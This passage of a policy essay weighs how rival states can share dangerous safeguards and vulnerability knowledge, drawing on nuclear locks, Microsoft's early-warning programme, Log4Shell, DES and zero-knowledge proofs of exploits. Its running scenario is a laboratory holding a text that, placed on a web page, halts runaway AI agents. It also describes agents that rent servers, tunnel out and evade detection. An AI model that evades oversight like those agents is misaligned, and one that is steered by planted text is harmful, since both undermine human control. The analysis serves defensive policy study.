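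Law alone looks like a weak explanation. Washington told China that a treaty stood in the way, but it helped France in a way that Ullman thought had almost certainly broken American law. When a president wanted a transfer badly enough, officials found a procedure for it. The law may still matter when nobody senior cares about a transfer, since it gives a cautious official an easy reason to refuse.

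Politics is a stronger alternative to Ding's explanation. The 1982 refusal is hard to explain by politics alone, because it came when the United States and China were cooperating against the Soviet Union. But the events of 1999 are just as hard to explain with Ding's account, because a scandal in Congress ended an exchange that scientists on both sides wanted to expand. In 1990, the Chinese had even let a group from Los Alamos tour Lop Nur and other weapons sites, although three of its five members worked in intelligence analysis. Hecker regarded that openness as extraordinary.

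Hecker's account suggests that trust may be partly a result of politics. Engineers in the Russian programme came to trust each other because their governments let them meet freely, while those in the Chinese programme lost touch because Washington restricted what they could discuss. If so, political restrictions can prevent sharing by preventing trust. Hecker still thought the two sides would need to trust each other before they could discuss weapon safety, which is why he wanted to begin with basic science.

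The cases also differ in the risk of proliferation and in how much the recipient could learn. American officials worried that knowledge shared with China might spread further, and that locks might lead Pakistan to deploy weapons it had kept in storage. Russia already had thousands of deployed weapons and had less to learn. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, compared with 45 or 46 for China, and Hecker recalls that Americans worked with the Russians as peers. A country loses little by explaining a safeguard to a rival that already knows nearly as much, whether or not it trusts that rival.

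Finally, the United States was the giver in every confirmed case, so the pattern may reflect one government's habits. Hecker and his colleagues thought Russia might also have been a giver, by helping China with PALs by 1994. Nobody has confirmed this, and most of the known Russian-Chinese cooperation concerned weapons science rather than safety. The two countries' weapons institutes had resumed contact only in 1992, after three decades of hostility. If Russia did help with complex locks so soon, either two years of contact were enough or Russia's need for money mattered more than trust.

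If it happened, the American refusal also failed by its own standards. China would have got its locks anyway, and the United States would have had no influence over their design and no better understanding of how China controlled its weapons.

A holder deciding what to share still has good reason to ask how complex a safeguard is, because complexity shows what kind of contact a transfer requires. The holder can share a safeguard with an enemy immediately if it is simple enough to explain in a speech. If engineers from both sides have to meet in person, the transfer depends on relationships that already exist when the emergency begins, and on politicians who will tolerate them. Political tolerance is at least as hard to secure as the relationships. Hecker compares a recent congressional report on research ties between American government laboratories and China to the Cox Report.

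### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

A rival may also refuse to believe an offer is genuine. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme to develop defences that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. He repeatedly promised to share the results with the Soviet Union, so that neither side would need to fear the other's missiles.

At their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told Reagan that he could not take the promise to share missile defences seriously. The United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or milking machines, he said, so sharing missile defences would amount to a second American revolution.

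Reagan seems to have meant it, but Gorbachev had good reasons for doubt. The defences did not exist yet, so Reagan gave up nothing by promising to share them, and a later president could have broken the promise. Until the handover, only the United States would have had a shield, and Soviet planners feared that it could then attack without suffering much in return. The offer's failure fits Ding's theory, because the offer would have been complex to carry out and the two sides did not trust each other. But Gorbachev's objection was simpler, as he judged the promise by how the United States behaved in smaller matters.

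Missile defence resembles a stop method more closely than a PAL does in one respect, because it works on somebody else's weapon. If the Soviet Union had received the American defences, it could have studied them to learn how to get its own missiles through, or used them to stop American ones. The Heron laboratory faces both dangers if it shares its method. Its offer would be easier to believe than Reagan's, because the laboratory can hand over the method tonight and the rival can test it at once.

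### A permissive action link for AI

Jason Matheny and the US National Security Commission on AI, on which he served, have called for a "permissive action link for AI". The commission, which Congress set up to advise on AI, issued its final report in 2021. The idea appeals because states could compete over AI and still share a safeguard against unauthorised use. RAND draws on the same nuclear history, and suggests that the United States may again want to make its competitors safer in its own interest.

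The comparison works well for controls that an owner puts on its own systems. A grid operator could require two people to enter codes before an AI agent changes a power station's settings. An American official could describe that arrangement in a speech, as McNaughton did with nuclear safeguards, and any country could build its own version. Sharing a more complex control, closely tied to the inner workings of a particular model, would probably require the kind of contact that the American and Russian laboratories had. A rival might also suspect a backdoor in any control supplied as finished software, as Pakistan did with nuclear locks.

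A method for stopping an AI system works less well against people who want to remove it. Designers of permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, could make a weapon destroy itself if someone tampered with it, and soldiers also guard each weapon. An open-weight model has neither protection, because anyone can work on a private copy.

The comparison with locks has a more basic problem when applied to a stop method. A weapon's owner chooses to install a lock, must do so before anything goes wrong, and keeps the code. A stop method works from outside, on a system whose owner may not have agreed to it or even know about it. McNaughton could describe American locks to the Soviet Union because the description gave it no power over American bombs, but the Heron paragraph gives its reader power over the laboratory's own agents.

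By Ding's measure, the paragraph should be easy to share, since it is simple and the rival could use it without meeting the laboratory's engineers. But the early locks, which were also simple, were safe to describe only because each weapon had its own secret code. The paragraph has no separate code, so describing it gives away the means to use it. A developer could build a stop control that worked more like a PAL, with a published design and a different secret code for each owner. The laboratory could then give the design to a rival and keep its own codes. But Heron's owners would have had to install that control before their agents stopped responding.

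## What happened when software flaws were shared across rival states

Governments have rarely offered a rival a nuclear safeguard, but technology companies often tell firms in rival states about software flaws. A company that sells the same program in Washington and Beijing has customers to protect in both places. These warnings, like the Heron paragraph, can help attackers as well as defenders. The best-documented cases involve the United States and China.

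### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

In 2008 Microsoft set up the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security firms details of flaws in its software before it releases the patches. Antivirus firms can then write rules to detect attacks on those flaws and have the rules ready for customers when the patches come out. According to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), about 100 firms belonged to the programme in 2025, and at least 19 were Chinese. Most got 24 hours' notice, but a smaller group that Microsoft had vetted got up to two weeks.

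The first known leak came in March 2012, when Microsoft patched a flaw in Remote Desktop Protocol, a Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. For each flaw, partners in the programme received an explanation, instructions for triggering it, advice on detecting attacks and a file that demonstrated it, according to iTnews' *Chinese firm leaked RDP exploit code*. Two days after the patch, Microsoft learned that code for crashing unpatched computers was circulating publicly. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012) that the details appeared to match what partners had received. In May, the company expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese firewall maker, for breaching its non-disclosure agreement, according to Wee's *MAPP Update* (2012).

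The evidence of a breach is strong because Microsoft investigated and named the firm, DPTech. But Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* reports that Microsoft would not explain how it had identified the firm or what exactly the firm had done. The harm from the leak is less clear. The code appeared after the patch, so it mainly saved attackers from having to work out the flaw themselves. It only crashed computers, and Microsoft knew of no public code that could take control of them.

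Suspicion fell on the programme again in 2021, after a Chinese group called Hafnium and others broke into Microsoft's Exchange email servers around the world. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was looking at two Chinese partners as possible sources of a leak, but Microsoft did not name them. China's foreign ministry replied that the country opposed all online attacks and that its laws protected data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* (2025).

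### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, demonstrated a way to break into SharePoint at a hacking competition in Berlin and won $100,000. Microsoft scheduled a patch for 8 July and told members of the programme about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Hackers began trying to exploit the flaws on 7 July, a day before the patch.

In *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), Microsoft describes two groups that exploited the flaws, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, as Chinese state actors, and believes with moderate confidence that a third, Storm-2603, is based in China. The victims included hospitals and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal.

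The case for a leak rests mostly on timing. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro called misuse by someone in the programme "the likeliest scenario" but did not know which firm was responsible, according to InnovationAus' *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert*. Other experts saw the simultaneous attacks by several groups as a sign of a leak.

Microsoft sent notices to partners 14 days, five days and one day before the patch. If it followed its usual practice, most partners heard only on the day the attacks began. A leak would therefore more likely have come from the vetted partners, who had known for longer. The attacks began 13 days after the first notice, which could have been enough time to build an exploit, as it sometimes was for the team that Ablon and Bogart studied.

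But there are other explanations. The Berlin competition had made it public that there was a way into SharePoint, and some hackers may have found it independently. Someone may also have stolen the details from Microsoft or from a partner that had kept its promises.

Even if there was a leak, it may not have caused most of the damage. The Wire China describes a massive campaign on 7 July, but Microsoft mentions only attempts on that date. From 8 July anyone could study the patch. Microsoft later had to issue more updates for closely related flaws, and it first saw Storm-2603 deploying ransomware on 18 July. Perfect secrecy before the patch might have prevented the earliest attacks without stopping the later ones.

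Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that Microsoft investigated whether the programme had leaked but would not discuss the investigation's status in August. Windows Central inferred from the restrictions Microsoft then imposed that the company had found leakers, but Microsoft had not said so. Beijing denied any involvement. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that China fought hacking in accordance with the law and objected to "smears" made in the name of cybersecurity.

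### Less detail and less notice for Chinese partners

Microsoft changed the programme in July 2025, before it had publicly blamed any partner. The new limits covered firms in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to their governments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These firms stopped receiving proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an attack and can help hackers build their own. They were to get a general written description instead, at the same time as the patch.

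By July 2026 Microsoft had built the restriction into a system of four tiers.

| Tier | Notice before the patch | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Firms that must report flaws to their governments |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Firms with no such duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced partners with no such duty |
| Validate | By invitation, with no published notice period | Highly trusted partners with no such duty |

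Firms in the Entry tier receive general information and no proof-of-concept code. Every applicant has to tell Microsoft about any obligation to report vulnerabilities to third parties. Alibaba, Baidu and Antiy Labs were still on Microsoft's list of partners in June 2026, so the company had chosen to tell Chinese firms less rather than expel them all. (It had removed Huawei in 2019 and Qihoo 360 in 2020, but because of American export controls, not leaks.)

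A rule based on legal duties spares Microsoft from having to prove who leaked. The six-hour limit also reduces the value of a leak, because everyone will soon have the patch. But the limit makes the warning less useful too. A security firm in Shanghai now has an afternoon to write a detection rule and no sample attack to test it on, so its customers may be less safe.

Two specialists on Chinese hacking disagree somewhat about what Microsoft owes its Chinese partners. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, told The Wire China that Microsoft was trying to protect its users in China and that some companies were abusing a trusted process. Adam Kozy, who runs the consultancy SinaCyber, thought Chinese partners were still worth having because they let Americans see what China could do. He wanted China to face consequences for leaks, but could not recall China ever fearing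 American reprisals over them. Expelling the firms would punish them, but it would also end the contact that Kozy values and do little to a government that can get flaws elsewhere.

### Meltdown and Spectre

In 2017 Google's Project Zero told Intel about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in processor design that let a program read data it should not be able to reach. They affected nearly every computer chip made in recent decades. Intel had to warn companies that needed to repair their own products, unlike Microsoft's partners, which sell protection for another company's product. Chipmakers and large technology companies worked on repairs in secret for about six months and planned to announce them on 9 January 2018, but the story came out on 3 January.

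Intel told selected customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws before they became public, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018). Defense One (2018) reported that witnesses at a Senate hearing that July said chipmakers had told numerous Chinese companies, including Huawei. The American government's computer emergency team found out when the public did. The committee's chairman said IBM was the only company that reported contacting the government beforehand, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*.

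Intel had a good technical reason to include the Chinese firms. Lenovo makes computers, and Alibaba rents out space on shared servers, where the flaws might have let one customer's program read another's data. Both needed advance notice to have repairs ready on the day of the announcement. Intel's reasons for leaving out the American government were weaker. It said that it had followed standard industry practice and had no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. According to Digital Trends, it also said that it had planned to brief the government before 9 January.

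Witnesses at the hearing thought the Chinese companies had probably told officials in Beijing. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, said any intelligence organisation would have been very interested in the flaws. HotHardware's *Intel Alerted Chinese Firms To Spectre-Meltdown Before The US Government* reports that Alibaba called the suggestion that it had shared the flaws with the government "speculative and baseless", and that Lenovo pointed to its non-disclosure agreement. Security experts had seen no evidence that anyone misused the information.

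That is mildly reassuring, because the secret was valuable and many people knew it for months. But it is far from proof, because a program that reads memory this way leaves little trace in ordinary logs. Senators still criticized Intel for telling foreign companies before the US government, and they would have had that complaint even if every recipient had kept the secret. The Heron laboratory could expect the same reaction if it called the rival's grid operator before its own government.

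### Log4Shell

In 2021 a warning went the other way, from China to the United States. Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that a vast number of Java applications use to record their activity. An attacker could use the flaw, later called Log4Shell, to take complete control of a machine. On 24 November Chen reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit behind Log4j. Log4j's developers had a patch by 6 December, several days before the flaw became widely known. Asia Financial quotes Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, praising Chen for making that possible.

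China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from its partnership for sharing information on cyber threats. The ministry had heard about the flaw from another organisation on 9 December, 15 days after Alibaba Cloud found it, according to *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch*, an article in Global Times, part of the Chinese state press. The ministry said it would decide after the six months whether to restore the partnership, based on the company's response.

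SecurityWeek reports that criminals and state-sponsored hackers exploited Log4Shell, probably starting before the patch came out. Nothing connects those early attacks to Chen's report. The attackers may have found the flaw themselves, or noticed the developers working on the fix in public.

If Alibaba Cloud had met the 48-hour deadline in Chinese law, the ministry would have known about the flaw by 26 November, ten days before a patch existed. Chen went straight to Apache instead, so fewer people knew during that time, and the ministry penalised the company for it. An engineer in China who found a way to halt a foreign company's AI agents would now have a clear reason to tell the ministry as well as the developer.

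### Where China's 48-hour reports go

A regulation that China issued in July 2021 and put into force that September requires companies doing business in China to report vulnerabilities in the products they make or use to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish details before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not release proof-of-concept code or exaggerate how serious a flaw is. Several of these rules resemble ordinary coordinated disclosure, but under the regulation the government learns of nearly every flaw before there is a patch.

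*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, traced the reports using Chinese regulations, membership lists and archived web pages.

1. A company reports the flaw to the industry ministry's database, which is not public.
2. The ministry has to share it with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team.
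3. CNCERT/CC runs a database of its own and gives partner organisations access to the reports.
4. Those partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service. They also include Beijing Topsec, a contractor for the Chinese military with links to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

The documents are good evidence that Chinese intelligence can see the reports, but the evidence that it uses them for attacks is more circumstantial. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future analysed a different database, which the Ministry of State Security runs itself, and concluded that the ministry had probably delayed publishing serious flaws so that its hackers could use them. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called the new regulation a likely cause. The Strategist's *How China is using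 network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took this as a sign that fears about the rule had come true, but Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

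Cary and Del Rosso looked at industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred flaws in these systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If the industry ministry had been passing its reports to the manufacturers, they would have released patches and the database would have published the flaws, so the drop suggests that some manufacturers were never told. One foreign company that reported flaws in its own products to the ministry said it received no reports of flaws that others had found in them.

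This evidence shows a route and a pattern, but it does not trace a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. The rule could also help defenders. If Chinese security firms can read the reports, they can write detection rules before a patch exists, which Cary and Del Rosso consider a significant advantage over the American system. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the firms have this access. When they asked CNCERT/CC for comment, it referred them to the press releases on its website.

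Some Chinese firms have a second channel to state security. Twelve of the 19 Chinese companies in Microsoft's programme were also "technical support units" for the Ministry of State Security's own database, according to The Wire China. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 of these support units in 2023. From the membership requirements, they estimated that the units supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, including at least 141 critical ones. A firm in both programmes had promised Microsoft to keep flaws secret and promised the ministry a steady supply of them. It could keep both promises by sending the ministry only flaws it had found itself, but Microsoft had no obvious way to check whether it did.

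### What Western companies gain from Chinese researchers

A company that cuts off a rival state's researchers loses the reports of flaws they would have sent it. Chen's is the most famous such report. An earlier Atlantic Council study, *Dragon Tails*, found that researchers in China were a significant source of vulnerabilities disclosed worldwide. Chinese teams also dominated international hacking competitions, where the flaws they demonstrated went to the makers to be fixed.

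Both governments have reduced this flow. In 2017 China stopped its researchers from travelling to foreign competitions. That year, the chief executive of Qihoo 360 said that vulnerabilities were "important strategic resources" and should stay in China. *Dragon Tails* found that Chinese firms reported significantly fewer flaws when the United States put them on its trade blacklist.

Losing even a few researchers may have a large effect. War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets* argues that China depends on a fairly small pool of elite civilian hackers to find important weaknesses in American technology. When one of them stops reporting flaws to Western companies, those companies lose reports they could use to fix their products, and Chinese intelligence may gain a source of exploits. A similar group would probably be the first in China to find a method for stopping an American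 AI model.

### Which terms of sharing went with leaks

| Case | What the recipients had | Longest known notice | Legal duty to report to the state | Evidence of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 2012 | Explanation and proof-of-concept code | Not public | The 2021 rule did not exist | Microsoft confirmed a breach, but the harm is unclear |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Details, possibly with proof-of-concept code | 14 days before the patch | Yes, for Chinese partners | Timing only |
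| Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–2018 | Details for preparing repairs | Up to about six months | The 2021 rule did not exist | None found |
| Log4Shell, 2021 | Private report to the developers | 12 days before the patch | Yes, for Alibaba Cloud | Early attacks with no known link to the report |

Of the information shared about software flaws, working attack code is the most clearly linked to a leak. Microsoft included such code in what it sent its partners in 2012, and similar code then appeared in public. In 2025, Microsoft stopped giving such code to Chinese firms but kept them in the programme.

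Long notice seems less decisive. It gives a recipient more time to build an exploit, and it may have mattered with SharePoint, but the companies repairing Meltdown and Spectre had the longest notice. Their own machines and customers were at risk, whereas a security firm that protects other people's products, and perhaps also sells services to the state, has less to lose if a flaw gets out. With so few cases, this explanation is only plausible, but it suggests that the Heron laboratory should prefer a recipient whose own systems the paragraph could shut down.

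A legal duty to report software flaws makes them harder to keep secret, but the absence of such a duty doesn't guarantee secrecy. DPTech broke its agreement nine years before China's reporting rule took effect, and the Exchange attacks in early 2021 also preceded it. Companies can share flaws with their governments voluntarily, for money or under pressure.

Leaks from Microsoft's programme have been rare, with one confirmed breach and two serious suspicions across roughly 200 monthly releases between 2008 and mid-2025. The true number could be much higher, because a spy who used a leaked flaw quietly against one target might never be noticed. A rate that Microsoft can tolerate might also be too high for the Heron laboratory, because Microsoft's customers can install the patch after a leak, but many copies of Heron would stay exposed.

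The laboratory also can't copy Microsoft's main precaution, because the paragraph is the working attack code. If the rival had a rule like China's, anything the laboratory sent to a grid operator could reach a ministry within two days and an intelligence service soon after. The operator's promise of secrecy would not change that, so before telling the operator, the laboratory should decide whether it is willing to tell the rival's government.

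## Choosing a form that passes on the defence and little of the attack

The Heron laboratory can help its rival in several ways without sending the paragraph. The table lists seven forms of help, from least to most revealing. The order is rough because a skilled reader can sometimes learn more from a patch than from a proof.

| Form | What the recipient gains | What it can work out | How it fails |
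|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Time to disconnect systems and start looking | That a danger exists, and roughly where | The recipient doubts it or cannot act on it |
| Signs of the problem | A way to find runaway agents in its own records | How the holder detects them | The agents change their behaviour, and finding them does not stop them |
| Patch without its explanation | Protection for systems that still accept updates | Often the flaw itself, by comparing versions | It never reaches the runaway copies |
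| Proof that a method exists | A reason to believe the holder and negotiate | That a search would succeed, and what kind of flaw to look for | The proof covers the wrong claim, or the program that checks it has a bug |
| Running the method for the recipient | Stopped agents | Whatever its logs record | The recipient refuses access or thinks it is under attack |
| Sealed tool | A remedy it can use without the holder | The method, if it watches the tool at work | The recipient suspects a backdoor or breaks the seal |
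| Full method | A remedy it can use at once and adapt | Everything | The recipient misuses it, loses it or passes it on |

### Warnings and signs

A warning is more useful if it includes an instruction, because the rival can follow an instruction without knowing the reason for it. But some instructions reveal the reason. "Disconnect Heron agents from the grid's controls" reveals almost nothing. "Don't let Heron agents read outside web pages" would show the rival's researchers that text on a page can affect the agents. If the rival followed that instruction, the paragraph could also no longer reach the agents it was meant to stop.

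The laboratory could share signs that help the rival find the agents, such as the servers that the copies have rented, the accounts they use and the traffic they produce. Alibaba's team traced ROME's tunnel by comparing firewall alerts with the agent's logs, and a grid operator with a good list of signs could do the same much faster. The laboratory should leave out any sign that points to the stop method, such as agents that go quiet just after reading a certain kind of page. It should also send the list where the agents cannot read it, because they may move if they see it.

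### A patch without its explanation

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) probably contains the most successful unexplained repair on record. IBM developed the cipher to protect messages between cash machines and banks, and it became an American government standard in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), one of its designers, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team had secretly strengthened it against an attack called differential cryptanalysis.

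DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes part of the message with part of a secret key and passes the result through eight lookup tables, called S-boxes.

1. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in a known way and gets the target machine to encrypt both.
2. The machine mixes the same key into both messages, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. The attacker therefore knows how the inputs to a table differ without knowing the key.
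3. Some input differences lead to a particular output difference more often than chance would. The attacker links these tendencies together, round by round, to predict how the two encrypted messages should differ.
4. When a pair of messages fits the prediction, the attacker can deduce part of the key.

IBM's team knew about this attack by 1974. It chose tables in which a given input difference led to any particular output difference in at most 8 of the 32 possible cases. It also arranged the connections between rounds so that an attacker would need many of these difference patterns to hold at once. The best published version of the attack required the target machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which made it useless in practice.

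IBM published the whole DES cipher but not the reasons for its design. After talks with the NSA, the team decided that publishing the reasons would reveal an attack that worked on many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage. Until outsiders published the attack in 1990, people who used DES were protected from it without learning how it worked.

The silence led many people to suspect that the designers were hiding a trap door. The Senate Intelligence Committee recorded early doubts among private computer scientists about the cipher's strength and how the government had chosen it. They had some reason to worry. Schneier's *The Legacy of DES* points out that the NSA cut the length of the key by more than half, and outsiders could see that this weakened the cipher, because a shorter key is easier to guess. An NSA official quoted in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011)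 said the agency had also changed the S-boxes to make them withstand practical attacks, but outsiders had no good way to tell what that change did.

A rival state would be at least as suspicious of an unexplained patch from the Heron laboratory. The secret would also be harder to keep, because the rival already has the old Heron and could compare it with the patched version. Researchers recovered several of IBM's design rules by studying the finished tables, even though they had no earlier version to compare them with.

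### Hash commitments

IBM's team could not show in 1977 that it had known about the attack unless it described the attack. Today a holder can at least prove later what it knew by using a hash function, a calculation that turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the document changes the whole string, and nobody has a practical way to work back from the string to the document or to find a second document that produces the same string.

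1. The laboratory writes down the paragraph, its test results and a long random number.
2. It computes the hash of that document and sends only the hash to the rival.
3. Later, it sends the document.
4. The rival computes the hash itself. If the two strings match, the laboratory has not changed a word since step 2.

The random number matters when the secret is short, because otherwise the rival could hash thousands of guesses and look for a match.

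Anthropic used this technique when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) admitted in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that some of their claims were hard to verify because they could not describe unpatched flaws. They instead published hashes of documents describing the flaws and exploits, and promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

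By 2 November Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 hashes. Until Anthropic tells a maintainer about a flaw, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity and the date of discovery once it has sent the report, and names the program and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the hashed record includes the steps for reproducing the flaw and a separate hash of the exploit, so a reader can check nearly everything afterwards.

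The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash. An outsider can rely only on the day the hash first appeared in public, so a holder that expects distrust should give its hash to the rival or a neutral party at once.

A hash also doesn't show whether the claim is true. Someone could commit to ten contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder by keeping withdrawn entries visible.

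A commitment has another drawback for the Heron laboratory. If the laboratory sends a hash in March and the paragraph in June, the rival will have proof that the laboratory knew for three months how to stop the agents and said nothing. The secret may also lose its value in those months. VulnCheck counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of exploits

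A zero-knowledge proof can show that an exploit works now, without revealing it. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that produces such proofs for ordinary software.

1. Both sides agree on the program and on what counts as a flaw, such as writing outside the memory set aside for a file.
2. Cheesecloth translates the program into instructions for a simple imaginary computer. It then builds a huge set of equations that have a solution only if some input makes that computer break the rule.
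3. The prover runs the exploit in private. The record of that run supplies the solution.
4. The prover and the verifier exchange messages that test the solution without showing it. A prover with no exploit would almost certainly fail.

The team tried it on three flaws that were already public, using a computer with 128 processor cores.

| Program | Flaw | Steps the program ran | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
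|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter for a games console | A malformed image overruns its memory | 5,000 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video program | A malformed GIF does the same | 79,000 | 1 hour 22 minutes | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, encryption software | Heartbleed, which leaks other users' data | 1.3 million | 36 hours 45 minutes | 460 GB |

Each proof still reveals the program, the kind of flaw and the maximum number of steps the exploit could need. The OpenSSL proof also shows which types of instruction moved the leaked data, but not that the flaw is in the "heartbeat" messages that gave Heartbleed its name.

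In 2023 that information was of little use, but it is more useful now because AI has made searching for flaws cheap. Carlini and colleagues found the old OpenBSD flaw, along with several dozen other problems, in about a thousand runs of Mythos Preview that cost under $20,000 in total. A state that knows for certain that a program contains a memory flaw would gladly spend that much.

Cheesecloth needs the program's source code. Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, removed that requirement for a small processor common in embedded devices. Their system handled 216 instructions a second. They wanted to help researchers who sell flaws to software makers and currently "prove" an exploit with a video, which is easy to fake. The maker could check the proof and set the payment aside before seeing the exploit. Two rival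 states could use the same sequence to agree on terms before either hands anything over. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes a similar use for blockchain programs, where the proof shows that a series of transactions would drain an account without revealing the transactions.

Green and colleagues warn that a proof of the wrong statement can be valid but meaningless. For example, "We know a text that makes Heron stop" would be true even if the text were just "please stop", typed by an operator. A useful statement would have to specify that the text arrives on an outside web page while the agent is working on somebody else's task, and that it makes the agent stop on most tasks, not just one that the laboratory picked.

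Speed is the other obstacle. A model with 10 billion weights needs roughly 20 billion operations to produce one token. At 216 operations a second, proving that token would take about three years. Newer proof systems are far faster, and people already use some of them for machine learning, but proving an agent's entire run would still be a research project, and the rival has no time for one because its grid is failing tonight.

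### What happened when Google proved that it had a secret

In March 2026 Google announced a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and many other systems with fewer computing resources than earlier methods. Babbush and Neven (2026) explain in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that the company consulted the US government and then published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the circuits, which are the sequences of operations the quantum computer would run.

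*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) claims that Google had a circuit with a certain hash, and that this circuit used at most 1,175 qubits (the quantum computer's units of memory) and gave the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. Google generated the inputs from the circuit's hash, which made it hard to pick tests that a faulty circuit would pass. The Heron laboratory could choose its test tasks the same way.

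The secret lasted two months, until Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published circuits that needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but at least 6.5% fewer of the most demanding operations. By September, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, had gone below the limits in one of Google's two proofs, though they caution that the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. Their circuits came out of an open contest, which *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes.

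Craig Gidney, who found Google's method, had expected this. Gidney (2026) notes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the main idea was already in a paper Google had published on another subject, and gives three reasons why such proofs fail to protect a secret. They draw attention to the problem. They confirm to everyone that a solution exists, which is sometimes the hardest thing to find out. They also show thieves and foreign governments whom to target. Gidney now thinks Google should simply have published the circuits.

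That conclusion is less convincing for a stop method. Nobody yet has a quantum computer that could run Google's circuits, so two months of secrecy achieved little. The same delay would be very useful to a laboratory that could protect its own agents in that time. The laboratory could also show its proof only to the rival, which would attract less attention. Gidney's other two reasons still apply in full, because the rival is the one that would search for the method or try to steal it.

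The proof could also be forged. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm exploited two bugs in the program that checked the circuit. Some invalid codes made the program perform a resource-intensive operation without counting it. The program also let an operation write its result over its own input, which erases information in a way that no quantum computer can. The firm produced a proof of a circuit that seemed to beat Google's on every measure and to use no resource-intensive operations, and Google's software accepted the proof. Google has fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims stand.

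The underlying software can also have flaws. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 flaws in the systems that generate such proofs, all since patched. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) examines compilers, which turn readable code into the program that runs. Of 88 known compiler bugs, 48 could produce a wrong result on the proof system that Google used. An AI agent then wrote harmless-looking changes that triggered such bugs in 11 of 20 real projects. In four cases the program gave a wrong answer that the system would have certified, and reading the source code would not have revealed the problem.

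A rival with good engineers will know all this. It may reasonably prefer a demonstration to a proof whose software came from the laboratory.

### Information barriers

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. They want to know whether a warhead is genuine before a country dismantles it, but the country does not want them to learn how the warhead works. The usual proposal is an information barrier. A detector measures the warhead's radiation, a sealed computer compares the measurement with a reference, and the inspectors see only a yes or a no.

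Neither side can easily trust the box, because the inspectors may fear that the host has rigged the answer and the host may fear that the box records its secrets. Glaser, Barak and Goldston add in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that barriers make the equipment more complicated and harder to certify. In 2014 the three proposed a method that never measures the secret.

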